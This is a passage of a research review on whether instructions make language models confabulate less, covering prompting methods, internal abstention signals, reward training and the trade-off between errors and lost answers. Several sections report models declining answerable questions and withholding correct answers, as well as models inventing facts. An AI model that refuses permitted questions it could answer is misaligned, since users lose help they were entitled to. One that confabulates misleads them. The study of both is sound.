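A prompt can also name a source, as in "According to Wikipedia, when did this happen?" If models recall facts best in the context where they learned them, naming the source might help. But the name is a much weaker cue than 100 words of the article, and a model that lacks the answer may invent one and attribute it to Wikipedia, which makes the invented answer more convincing.

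If the prompt includes a document, the model can quote the relevant passage before it answers. This is more like letting a witness consult their notes than jogging their memory. Telling the model to quote doesn't guarantee an accurate quotation, because the model generates quotations the same way it generates any other text. *RecaLLM* (2026) describes a stricter method. Once the model starts a quotation, the software lets it choose only tokens that continue an exact passage from the document or from the model's own earlier text. The model can still choose an irrelevant passage, misunderstand the passage, or copy its own earlier mistakes.

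### When more searching leads to invention

The facts a model recites may be false. Gekhman and colleagues used two sets of questions. On one, reasoning with only true facts led to the right answer 41% of the time, compared with 26% for reasoning with at least one false fact. On the other, the figures were 71% and 32%.

These gaps overstate the harm, because hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared different attempts at the same question, and attempts with false facts were still right less often. They inferred this from fitted lines with slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no effect. But some of the percentages were based on as few as ten attempts, and the random error from so few attempts also flattens a fitted line.

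Reasoning for longer can also make a model answer questions it should not answer. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models at several lengths of reasoning. They told most of the models to say "I don't know" unless they were sure of the answer. Beyond a modest length, more reasoning rarely produced more correct answers.

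Longer reasoning often produced more wrong answers. On a collection of short factual questions, errors rose by 9 percentage points in GPT-5, more than 15 in GPT-5 mini and 25 in gpt-oss-20b. Of gpt-oss-20b's new errors, 95% were on questions it had declined to answer when it reasoned less. Grok-3 mini made about 4 points fewer errors when it reasoned more, but 93% of the errors it avoided became "I don't know" instead of right answers. In these last two models, longer reasoning mostly shifted the report criterion, making gpt-oss-20b more willing to answer and Grok-3 mini less willing, and did little to improve retrieval.

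Some of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning looks like a false memory developing from a guess. In response to a question about when a researcher had received an honour, its reasoning began with "maybe in 2005". It then mentioned a CV and a website, neither of which the model could open, and ended up "fairly sure" of the date, which was wrong. Similarly, people who repeatedly picture a childhood event that never happened can come to remember it.

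There is a limit to what reasoning can achieve without outside information. The reasoning depends only on the question and on what training left in the model, so it can't contain more information about the right answer than the model already does. In symbols, I(A; R) ≤ I(A; M), where A is the right answer, R the model's reply, M the trained model, and I the amount of information that one gives about the other. If there are m equally likely answers, the model fails to give the right one with a probability of at least

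1 − (I(A; M) + log 2) / log m.

If the model never learned a person's birthday, I(A; M) is zero and m is 365, so the model must get it wrong at least 88% of the time, however long it reasons. The formula gives only a minimum, and a blind guess would be wrong 99.7% of the time.

This limit is compatible with the benefits of reasoning that Calderon and Gekhman and their colleagues found. Reasoning can help a model recall a fact it has learned. Calderon and colleagues report that models trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had learned but couldn't recall directly, and only 5% to 20% of the facts they apparently hadn't learned.

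Longer reasoning helped GPT-5 mini on a set of difficult questions only when the model could look up outside information with a search tool. With the tool, longer reasoning raised accuracy from 41% to 53% and cut errors from 17% to 8%. Without the tool, accuracy stayed the same and errors rose by more than 10 percentage points.

The comparison with witnesses fails here because someone prompting a model usually can't tell whether it ever learned the fact in question. A police interviewer usually knows that the witness was at the scene, so the witness probably has a memory to retrieve. If the model never learned the fact, there is nothing for the prompt to help it retrieve.

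### Checking a draft with separate questions

A witness who goes through events in a different order may notice something they missed the first time. For models, the best-known counterpart is Chain-of-Verification, a method from 2023. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes it as a process in which the model writes a draft, lists questions that would test the facts in it, answers each question independently and then revises the draft. If the draft says that a chemist was born in Vienna, one question might be where she was born. Answering without the draft in view matters because the model may otherwise repeat "Vienna".

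Chain-of-Verification can't correct an error if the model doesn't have the right fact. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) reports a test of four models on molecular formulas, crystal structures and formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements). On formation energies, the models gave wrong answers 29.5% of the time with Chain-of-Verification and 31.3% without it, a difference the researchers count as no improvement. Tools that looked up the correct value did reduce errors.

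Checking may work better when the model has learned the fact but the question runs in the opposite direction from the text that stated it. In Calderon and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 recalled 83% of learned facts when the question ran in the same direction as the article, but only 74% when it ran the other way. For most models, the reversed questions were no harder when they came with a list of options. So a model that can't name the band might still recognise it, and a prompt to list several candidates and then test each one could help, though it would also give the model more chances to settle on a wrong answer.

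*VeriHarness* (2026) gives other reasons why a model might catch its own mistakes. Its answers may differ across several attempts at a task, and a separate check can focus on one claim or look for evidence that the first attempt missed. Disagreement between attempts is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

Researchers now also train models to check themselves instead of relying on a prompt. In each training example in *Do I Really Know?* (2026), a model answers a question, answers a related question without seeing its first answer, and then answers the original question again. The example ends with a judgement of whether the answers agree.

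### Long answers and short ones

Telling witnesses to "report everything" makes them give more details, both true and false. Asking a model for a longer answer has the same effect. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. They checked each statement against Wikipedia and, if necessary, Google search results. The share of correct statements fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. For 140 other topics, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

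If the number of statements grew in proportion to length, about 89% of the statements added in the longest biographies were correct, which is similar to the accuracy of the extra details in the first trial of the cognitive interview. But anyone checking a 500-word biography would have more than eight times as many errors to find as in a 100-word one.

The researchers tested whether an early mistake leads to later ones by changing a fact in the first sentence of a biography, such as a date of birth, and letting the model continue. The rest of the biography was just as accurate as before. Accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it moved between several, so the researchers concluded that the model was running out of reliable facts. Witnesses seem to run out too, since the new details they give in a second interview are less accurate than those in the first.

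Asking for a short answer can increase confabulation when a question contains a false premise, even though these results make short answers look safer. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questions based on satirical articles and joke posts as part of *Phare*, a set of safety tests. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party won the elections. No country had such a plan, but in one sample answer, a model named Italy and described a confidential agreement between the French and Italian governments.

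Each model answered about 430 questions under neutral prompts and about 446 under prompts that asked for a brief answer, for instance "in a few words". Three of the tested models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also judged by majority vote whether each answer presented the satire as fact. With the brief prompts, 11 of the 17 models did significantly worse, by up to 20%. The other six, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, did not change significantly.

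Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, suggests that the models did worse because a good rebuttal takes more words. That may be part of the reason, but a rebuttal can be as short as "No country does." Asking for a few words may also imply that a short answer exists, just as ending a sentence in "because" implies that there is a reason.

The experiment covered only models that don't reason before answering. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) covers newer models, including some that do. These were better at rejecting false claims that a user stated openly, but no better at noticing false premises within questions. The update doesn't repeat the comparison of brief and neutral prompts, so it doesn't show whether brevity still does as much harm.

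For questions without a false premise, brevity might help. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, reports that limits on length, such as 50 words for mathematics, raised large models' accuracy by 26 percentage points. But that gain was on 115 problems Hakim selected from 1,485 because large models did worse on them than small ones. Almost any change of prompt would probably improve scores on problems chosen this way, because some of the original failures would have been due to chance. The problems also tested mathematics, reading and general knowledge, not whether models invent facts.

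*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports a much larger effect. A prompt that set the length and structure of the answer cut the hallucination rate from 84% to 12% in one model trained to follow instructions and from 73% to 15% in another. A third model without this training hardly improved. The paper notes that the prompt may have changed which facts the models stated, so the drop doesn't show that they became more reliable on the same facts.

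Short answers also have a scoring advantage, because they contain fewer claims that could be wrong. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) examined this in answers based on supplied documents, with 50 answers for each type of prompt. Concise answers seemed more faithful to the documents than long ones, but were less faithful once the researchers accounted for length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that false answers tend to be longer than true ones. Length may therefore help to detect false answers, but shortening a false answer wouldn't necessarily make it true.

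### Do models become vaguer when they are unsure?

People who aren't sure of a date can give a decade instead. Models seem to do this rarely when they answer short factual questions. In Calderon and colleagues' experiment, fewer than 5% of responses were correct at a different level of precision, impossible to verify or not real attempts at an answer. But the prompts asked for only the answer, as concisely as possible, which discourages a reply like "some time in the 1980s".

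Asking for brevity can make answers less complete without making them less precise. *BenchOverflow* (2026) reports that a reminder to be concise turned some full answers into partial ones in several models, including Gemini-2.5-Flash, mainly by removing supporting detail. If a model leaves the month out of a date, its answer is less complete, but the year is still just as hard to get right. Replacing the year with a decade makes the claim less precise and therefore easier to get right.

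Goldsmith and colleagues let students choose between precise and coarse answers, and their experiment would be easy to repeat with a model. The model could give both a year and a decade for each event and then choose which to report. If it chose as well as the students did, telling it to be less specific when unsure could prevent some false statements and still give the user part of an answer.

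## Does a model have a sense of not knowing that an instruction can reach?

Language models have internal signals that partly separate the questions they can answer from those they can't, and changing these signals changes how often a model declines to answer. Telling a model to abstain when unsure can make it use these signals, but only to a limited extent, and the effect depends on the wording and the model's training. A "sense of not knowing" here means a signal that researchers can measure inside a model, whether or not it resembles the human feeling.

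### Which way a model leans

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, used the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens to measure whether it leans towards answering or declining. They listed 17 words that typically begin a refusal to answer, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "Cannot". For each question, they computed a margin:

margin = highest score among all other words − highest score among the 17 declining words

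A margin of zero or more means the model leans towards answering. A model could start one way and then change course, so the researchers compared the margin with complete replies. It matched what the model did 97.6% of the time.

The test covered ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and three collections of questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions are about things nobody knows in one collection, and come with a text that lacks the answer in the other two. A randomly chosen answerable question had a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. The margin therefore contains information about whether a question has an answer.

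Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues present this as the problem to explain, but their appendix shows that the models also leaned towards declining 29% of the answerable ones. On average, the models were about as likely to make either error, though individual models differed widely.

| Model and type of question | Separation score | Unanswerable, leaned towards answering | Answerable, leaned towards declining |
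|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, questions that combine several texts | 0.88 | 2% | 74% |
| Ministral 3 14B, questions about one passage | 0.86 | 52% | 5% |

The two models separated the questions about equally well, but Llama's criterion was far too strict and Ministral's far too loose. Telling the models to be more careful would probably improve Ministral's performance and worsen Llama's.

Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether an instruction changes the margin. This would be easy to test, since it only requires computing the margin with and without a sentence such as "do not make things up". If the margin fell by the same amount on every question, the instruction would have changed only the criterion. If it fell more on unanswerable questions, the instruction would have improved discrimination.

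### Early commitment and late correction

The researchers also looked for the parts of each network that determine the margin. They gave each candidate part an adjustable setting between off and on, and tuned the settings to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the tuning twice, once with steady pressure to turn every part on and once with pressure to turn every part off. The parts whose settings resisted this pressure were the ones that determined the margin, and they made up about 5% of the network in a typical model.

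Through the first 80% of a network's layers, the margin moved towards answering, even on unanswerable questions that the model eventually declined. It then dropped sharply on those questions, but kept rising for a while on the ones the model wrongly answered. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that early layers increasingly commit the model to answering, and later layers often correct this too weakly.

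To test this, they tripled the output of the parts of the model they had labelled as promoting abstention. The share of unanswerable questions the model wrongly answered fell from 30% to 20%, but the share of answerable questions it wrongly declined rose from 32% to 42%. Tripling the output of the parts labelled as promoting commitment had the opposite effect. By these averages, discrimination (d′) stayed between 1.0 and 1.1 throughout, so almost all of the change was in the criterion.

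The evidence for the labels is weaker than the evidence for the timing. A part counts as promoting abstention if it pushes the margin higher on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, but a useful correction would do the opposite. The paper's worked example is a part that pushes towards answering on every question. Switching off the parts labelled as promoting abstention should make a model less likely to decline, but it made four of the ten models more likely to. Switching off the parts labelled as promoting commitment made nine of the ten models more likely to answer, which is also the opposite of what the label implies. The network may well make a correction late, but these experiments don't clearly identify which parts make it.

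The network contains better information about whether to answer than its replies reflect. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small program to decide whether the model should answer, using the contributions of the parts they had found. The program chose correctly on 81% of questions, compared with 69% for the margin alone, and wrongly declined 13% of answerable questions, compared with 32%. A similar program that used the contributions of randomly chosen parts did no better than the margin. On two collections that weren't used in training, the gain shrank to about 7 percentage points, so some of the original gain probably came from learning the style of particular questions.

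This evidence all concerns questions that have no answer, or none in the supplied text. Research on names comes closer to the problem of facts that a model never learned.

### Known and unknown names

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a mechanism in which a model declines to answer by default. The mechanism involves features, which are patterns of activity that researchers can associate with concepts. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) summarises the work as showing that features indicating a familiar name suppress the default, so the model answers. If these features become active when the model lacks the relevant fact, it confabulates. The Anthropic researchers could produce both refusals and confabulations by altering the features.

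Javier Ferrando and colleagues found related features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, by comparing basketball players, films, cities and songs the model knew with ones it didn't. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline nearly every question about unfamiliar names, while strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether the model relies on these features in ordinary use. They first reproduced the earlier result by strengthening the "unknown" feature, which raised abstention on questions about unknown names from 33% to 79%. But this method adds a signal about twice as large as all the model's normal activity at that point. When they instead set the feature to a value near the top of its natural range, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could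 easily be chance.

They then paired questions about known and unknown names and copied the "unknown" feature's value from one to the other. Copying it into questions about known names reproduced only 12% of the normal difference in abstention, and this result too could have been due to chance.

In another test, the model was 11 percentage points more accurate about the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and others like it when the question used the common name instead of a rare alias such as "BFP4F". Copying all of the model's activity at the end of the common name into the question with the alias recovered nearly the whole gain. Copying only the "known" feature recovered none of it, so the useful information about the name was elsewhere in the model's activity.

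Broader measures did better. Che and Li averaged a model's activity over known names and over unknown ones, and used the difference as a direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the position along this direction from questions about unknown names into questions about known ones reproduced 89% of the normal difference in abstention. Copying it the other way removed only 7% of the difference. In Gemma, the figures were 27% and 61%. The direction was nearly enough to make Llama decline to answer, but Llama hardly depended on it at that point in the network. These models don't seem to have a single "I don't know" switch, so an instruction probably has to work through several overlapping signals.

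### Different reasons for declining

Models also decline to answer for different reasons, and an instruction may not separate them. Itai and colleagues compared three of these reasons in Qwen3-4B. For missing knowledge, they paired questions such as "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" with the same question about a novel that doesn't exist. For ambiguity, they asked when the film *Casino Royale* came out, with or without the year that identifies which film. For safety, they paired harmful requests with harmless ones, such as a tutorial on picking a lock with one on planning meals.

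They computed a direction for each reason from 64 pairs, then added it to the model's activity or subtracted it. Adding the ambiguity or missing-knowledge direction made the model decline more, and subtracting any of the three made it decline less. The three directions were slightly similar, scoring 0.09 to 0.19 on a scale where 1 means identical. Two random directions in this model would typically score within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is small but probably real.

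The overlap affected the model's answers. The researchers asked it who played Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*. Without intervention, the model wrote in its reasoning that it didn't recall such a character. When they subtracted the *safety* direction, it named a made-up actress, Emily Lacey. Training a model to refuse fewer harmless requests could therefore also make it confabulate more, though a single example can't show how often. Itai and colleagues chose the intervention strength that changed abstention most without garbling the text, so Che and Li's objection to unnaturally strong changes may apply here too.

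Instructing a model can be imprecise in the same way as altering its network. *Dr. No* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images by instructing them to reply "unanswerable" if an image lacked the needed information. The instruction affected answers in general, not only those to unanswerable questions. On one set of questions, the models handled unanswerable cases much better, but their accuracy on answerable ones collapsed.

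### Does confidence control abstention?

The most direct evidence that models use confidence to decide whether to answer comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options and measured how much probability each model gave to its chosen answer. They used other questions to work out how to adjust these probabilities to match how often the answers were right.

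They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. In the prompt, they told the model to "be very careful", warned that some questions might have no correct answer and added, "It's better to be safe than sorry." In fact, every question had a correct answer among the options.

GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. The less confident it had been at first, the more likely it was to abstain, and confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its subject or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text. When GPT-4o's confidence was 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

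But confidence explained only about a tenth of the variation in abstention, and the cautious prompt improved accuracy only slightly. GPT-4o got 64% of questions right without the fifth option. When it could abstain, 69% of the answers it gave were right. Per 100 questions, abstaining prevented 23 errors but lost 34 correct answers.

GPT-4o could have chosen which questions to answer much better by using its own probabilities, which were higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 90% of the time. If it had answered the same number of questions but picked those with the highest probabilities, about 94% of its answers would have been right, assuming the bell-shaped curves of signal detection theory. The false warning that some questions had no correct answer may have led it to abstain for reasons other than low confidence.

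The researchers altered confidence inside Gemma 3 27B to test whether it causes abstention. They took the difference between the model's activity on 25 questions it had answered confidently and on 25 it had answered hesitantly, all correctly, and used it as a signal they could add or subtract. At the strongest low-confidence setting, the model abstained on 66.5% of new questions, compared with 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. The added signal was at most 6% of the size of the model's normal activity, far smaller than the one Ferrando and colleagues used, so Che and Li's objection is weaker here.

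However, Kumaran and colleagues sorted the questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the option to abstain. Their signal may therefore have included a direct tendency to abstain as well as low confidence in the answers. The experiment shows that this internal signal controls abstention but doesn't fully separate doubt from a readiness to abstain.

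Gemma's measured confidence was also a poor guide to which answers were wrong, separating them from right answers with a score of just 0.62. Lowering it from the most confident setting to the least confident one therefore made Gemma withhold about 30 right answers and 29 wrong ones per 100 questions, and the accuracy of the answers it still gave rose only from 54% to 59%.

Models can also state their confidence in words. The researchers showed each model its earlier answer and asked it to choose a description of its confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These descriptions separated right from wrong answers less well than the probabilities did, but they helped to predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for the probabilities. Abstention therefore seems to depend on more than one kind of self-assessment.

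### When the wording doesn't reach the signal

Kumaran and colleagues then told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o responded to the threshold but didn't apply the number literally. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered under any threshold below 80%, but it was already as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was about 46%.

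The same prompt barely worked on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model rewrite the prompt in 20 ways without changing its meaning. With 13 of these versions, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%. The researchers used the most effective version for their main experiment, so a user's first attempt at a prompt may work less well on Gemma than those results suggest.

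Gemma therefore had an internal signal that controls abstention, but one ordinary wording of the instruction hardly engaged it. The researchers left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of their analysis. It abstained on only 4% of questions even when the prompt urged it to be safe. Their finding that confidence predicted abstention in every model thus covers only models that responded to the instruction.

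### What connects the words to the signal?

In *Is telling a model to "not hallucinate" absurd?* (2024), the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg, posting as yoavg, argued that such an instruction can work if the model has an internal mechanism that indicates when it is making things up and can influence what it does, and if the model connects the words of the instruction with that mechanism. Goldberg thought developers could easily teach this connection by showing a model contrasting examples. He guessed that they had probably already done so in strong commercial models because the phrase was so common.

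In support of the first condition, he cited research in which a program could detect from a model's internal activity whether a statement was false or a question unanswerable. He reasoned that if an outside program can use this information, training should be able to make the model use it too. Later results from Nguyen and from Kumaran and their colleagues support the first condition, though the information is imperfect and the models use it poorly.

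Goldberg also suggested that training could make a model choose its most probable answer more consistently, and so pick a wrong one by chance less often. This could help only when the right answer is already the most probable. In the experiment with invented medical details, making the models' choices less random had no significant effect.

One commenter objected that adjusting text cannot reveal which of several possible worlds is the real one. This is a good reason to doubt that an instruction could supply a missing fact, but Goldberg's argument doesn't require that, because a model can decline to guess without finding out what is true. Whether training creates the connection he described is a harder question.

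### Training models to say "I don't know"

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, used rewards to train two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B. For questions from medical entrance exams, the prompt offered four options plus "I Don't Know" and always included the instruction "Answer only if you are certain, else choose I Don't Know." During training, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, while the researchers varied the reward for "I Don't Know".

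As with the I-CALM payoffs, this reward sets the threshold for answering. The table shows the threshold for each reward and how the models behaved after training with it.

| Reward for "I Don't Know" | Threshold | Granite: declined | Granite: accuracy of answers given | Qwen: declined | Qwen: accuracy of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 7% | 48% | 7% | 71% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 49% | 0% | 61% |
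| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 50% | 7% | 64% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 71% | 16% | 67% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 100% | – | 41% | 82% |

Every row used the same instruction to answer only if certain, yet Granite answered everything after one kind of training and nothing after another. This fits Goldberg's view that the effect of such an instruction depends on training. The rewards also explain some of the pattern. At a reward of −0.5, the threshold equals the chance of guessing right among four options, so declining never gives a higher expected reward than answering, and neither model declined.

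Training clearly changed how often the models declined, but its effect on their judgement was much less clear. With the highest reward, Qwen gave 48 right answers and 10 wrong ones per 100 questions, compared with 65 and 27 before training. Measured against its results with no option to decline, its d′ for discrimination was about 0.9 before training and 1.0 after it. The tests had only about 100 questions, too few to detect or rule out a modest improvement.

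The study also only partly tests Goldberg's second condition, because the instruction was present throughout. Training may have linked the behaviour to those words, or it may have made the models decline more whatever the prompt said. Testing the trained models without the instruction would show which. Moon's attempt to train a model on stated thresholds gives some reason for doubt, since an unrelated request to keep replies short undid much of the model's caution.

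Training with rewards can strengthen only behaviour that a model already shows. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite output "I don't know" less than 0.1% of the time before training, even when instructed to answer only if certain. There were therefore almost no such replies to reward, and after training Granite never declined to answer. It made fewer errors only because it solved more of the problems.

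Jha and colleagues tried to get around this by first showing the models examples of declining. In one version, they replaced the correct answers to a random 30% of the medical questions with "I don't know", then trained with rewards as before. At a reward of −0.25, Granite declined 21% of the medical questions, but its remaining answers were right only 49% of the time, about the same as before any training, so it had not learned which questions to decline.

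In another version, the examples paired "I don't know" with questions that the model had actually got wrong. This worked no better, although it should have tied the phrase to a real lack of knowledge. On the mathematics problems, Granite declined 44% of the time and got 39% of its remaining answers right, compared with 50% when it originally had to answer everything. About 60% of the examples ended in "I don't know", and the researchers think that this was too many and that the model's performance never recovered. Linking the words to the right signal is evidently harder than Goldberg expected, at least in small models.

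### How this compares with people

Kumaran and colleagues modelled their experiment on research in which animals choose whether to take a test or skip it. They describe the result as consistent with "metacognitive control", or using confidence to regulate one's own behaviour. Koriat and Goldsmith described much the same process in people. Researchers have shown that a model's measured confidence predicts abstention and that altering a related internal signal changes how often the model abstains, which would be hard to test in a person. They haven't shown that a model feels unsure, and the resemblance between a model's familiarity features and a person's sense that a name is familiar is only an analogy. Models also seem to use the signal less well. Koriat and Goldsmith's students and GPT-4o both got 64% of multiple-choice questions right when they had to answer. When they could decline, the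 students' accuracy rose to 84% under an equal penalty for errors, while GPT-4o's rose to 69%. However, the questions were different, and the students knew the exact penalty for an error, whereas GPT-4o had only a vague and partly false warning.

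## What do these instructions cost in lost answers and helpfulness?

Instructions to abstain prevent errors, but they also reduce the number of correct answers. In three experiments described earlier, people and models lost between 0.5 and 1.5 correct answers for each error they avoided. That loss matters much less to someone checking a drug dose than to someone collecting ideas. People also dislike hearing "I don't know", and in one experiment they were less satisfied with a refusal than with a false answer.

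### Correct answers lost for each error avoided

Suppose that out of 100 questions, a model gets R₀ right and W₀ wrong without an instruction, and R₁ right and W₁ wrong with it. The price of the instruction is

price = (R₀ − R₁) / (W₀ − W₁)

The students Koriat and Goldsmith tested, for example, got 64% of multiple-choice questions right and 36% wrong when they had to answer, but about 47% right and 9% wrong when they could skip. Per 100 questions, they lost 17 right answers and avoided 27 errors, or about 0.6 right answers lost for each error avoided. The table compares these students with GPT-5 mini, which Zong and colleagues allowed to say "I don't know" if uncertain, and GPT-4o, which Kumaran and colleagues told to be very careful.

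| | Coverage | Right answers lost | Errors avoided | Price | Price of random skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, equal penalty | 56% | 17 | 27 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 mini, permission | 29% | 23 | 45 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o, cautious prompt | 43% | 34 | 23 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The last column shows how many right answers random skipping would lose for each wrong answer it avoided. This ratio is R₀/W₀, because random skipping removes right and wrong answers in proportion to how common they are. GPT-5 mini lost the fewest right answers per wrong answer avoided, but it got so many questions wrong to begin with that even random skipping would have lost only 0.9. For each wrong answer avoided, the students lost about a third as many right answers as random skipping would have, and GPT-4o lost more than four-fifths as many.

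These experiments are only roughly comparable, because they used different questions and only the students had money at stake. The share of questions answered also differed, and the price usually rises as that share falls. With the longer I-CALM prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions, the same share as the students, at a price of only 0.3.

A figure for lost answers or helpfulness therefore means little without the coverage, the share of questions the model answers. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first makes far fewer errors, but the second might be just as accurate if it answered only the 5% it was surest of.

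The number of right answers lost per error avoided is also an average, so it can hide a worse ratio among the last answers dropped. In the example of 100 questions from the first section, dropping the worst 60 loses 0.4 right answers per error avoided, but the last 30 of those 60 lose one right answer per error avoided. If an error does 0.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good, it is better to drop only the first 30.

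### A drug dose and a brainstorm

An instruction is worthwhile if the number of right answers lost per error prevented is lower than the harm of an error divided by the benefit of a right answer. A nurse who gets a wrong dose from a model could injure a patient, while a nurse who gets "I don't know" only has to look the dose up. If an error does 50 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the loss per error prevented is low for every method in the table, including random skipping. At that ratio, the model should answer only when it is at least 98% sure.

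A programmer brainstorming possible causes of a software fault will test each suggestion anyway, so a bad one wastes a minute, and a good one may solve the problem. If an error does a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good, every instruction in the table loses too many right answers for the errors it prevents. An instruction in a general chatbot's system prompt applies to both the nurse and the programmer.

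### Answering better and choosing better

A method that reduces errors at a given coverage must make the model answer more questions correctly or choose better which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues separate the two with a formula for the error rate among the answers given:

error rate = r/c − A − D(1 − c)/c

Here r is the error rate when the model answers everything, c is coverage, and D is the share of withheld answers that were wrong. A is the net number of answers the method corrected (wrong answers made right minus right answers made wrong), divided by the number of questions answered.

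If the method only withholds answers and doesn't change them, A is zero and the method loses (1 − D)/D right answers for each error it avoids. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which answers to withhold. By this measure, the better one lost 0.18 right answers per error avoided, and the worse one lost 0.68.

Zhang and colleagues applied the formula to TruthRL, which trains a model by scoring right answers 1, wrong answers −1 and abstentions 0. On average, 84% of the answers the trained model withheld were wrong. A separate program using semantic entropy did just as well when applied to the model without TruthRL training. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from answering more questions correctly rather than from better decisions about when to abstain.

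The researchers then trained models only to answer correctly and let a separate program withhold doubtful answers. At the same coverage, the error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's on average. They tested only three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and did not test instructions. But the same formula could show whether an instruction improves a model's answers or only its choice of which answers to give.

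### Models that decline half the questions

Some models decline to answer very often even without an instruction to do so. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on people, businesses, paintings and other subjects picked at random from Wikidata, a public database. For each subject, the model had to write an overview of about 200 words that included three facts, such as the actor Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children. The open model gpt-oss-20b declined 56% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 49%, while GPT-4.1 declined fewer than 1%.

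The table shows two pairs of models. An overview counted as fabricated if it didn't resemble the subject's Wikipedia description.

| Model | Declined | Fabricated overview | Acceptable overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 30% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3% | 59% | 39% |
| GPT-5 mini | 50% | 4% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.4% | 22% | 78% |

Llama and Gemma wrote the same share of acceptable overviews, but Llama declined more often and fabricated about half as many. Declining lost no useful answers only if Llama had no useful information about the subjects it declined. It may have had more information than Gemma and left some of it unused.

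The comparison between GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 mini suggests that caution loses many acceptable answers. If both models have knowledge of equally many subjects, GPT-5 mini's caution lost 1.8 acceptable overviews for each fabrication it avoided. That estimate may be too pessimistic, because in the experiment where researchers told GPT-5 mini to guess, they found that its usual caution lost only about 0.1 right answers for each error it avoided.

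An acceptable overview could still contain false details. Among the stronger models, about 40% of responses got one of the three requested facts wrong. The software that sorted the overviews agreed with human judges only 79% of the time, so small differences between models may not be real.

### Current frontier models

Independent tests of newer models show the same tradeoff. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and had a net score of 46, so it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it didn't get right. Those two figures imply it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and declined or only partly answered the other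 37%.

Claude Fable 5.1 therefore gave about 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon. It is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, as in a brainstorm, and Gemini 4 Carbon is the better choice otherwise.

A model can also be too cautious to score well. Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to 4% of the questions it didn't get right, the lowest rate of any model. But it wasn't among the top three on net score, so it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly.

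Models have improved on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced it, even the best models scored only slightly above zero. The newer version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the real improvement is larger than the increase in scores.

A newer model can be less cautious than its predecessor. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower, so the extra errors slightly outnumber the extra right answers. Returning to the older model's caution would mean losing slightly less than one right answer for each error avoided.

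### Agents that should stop

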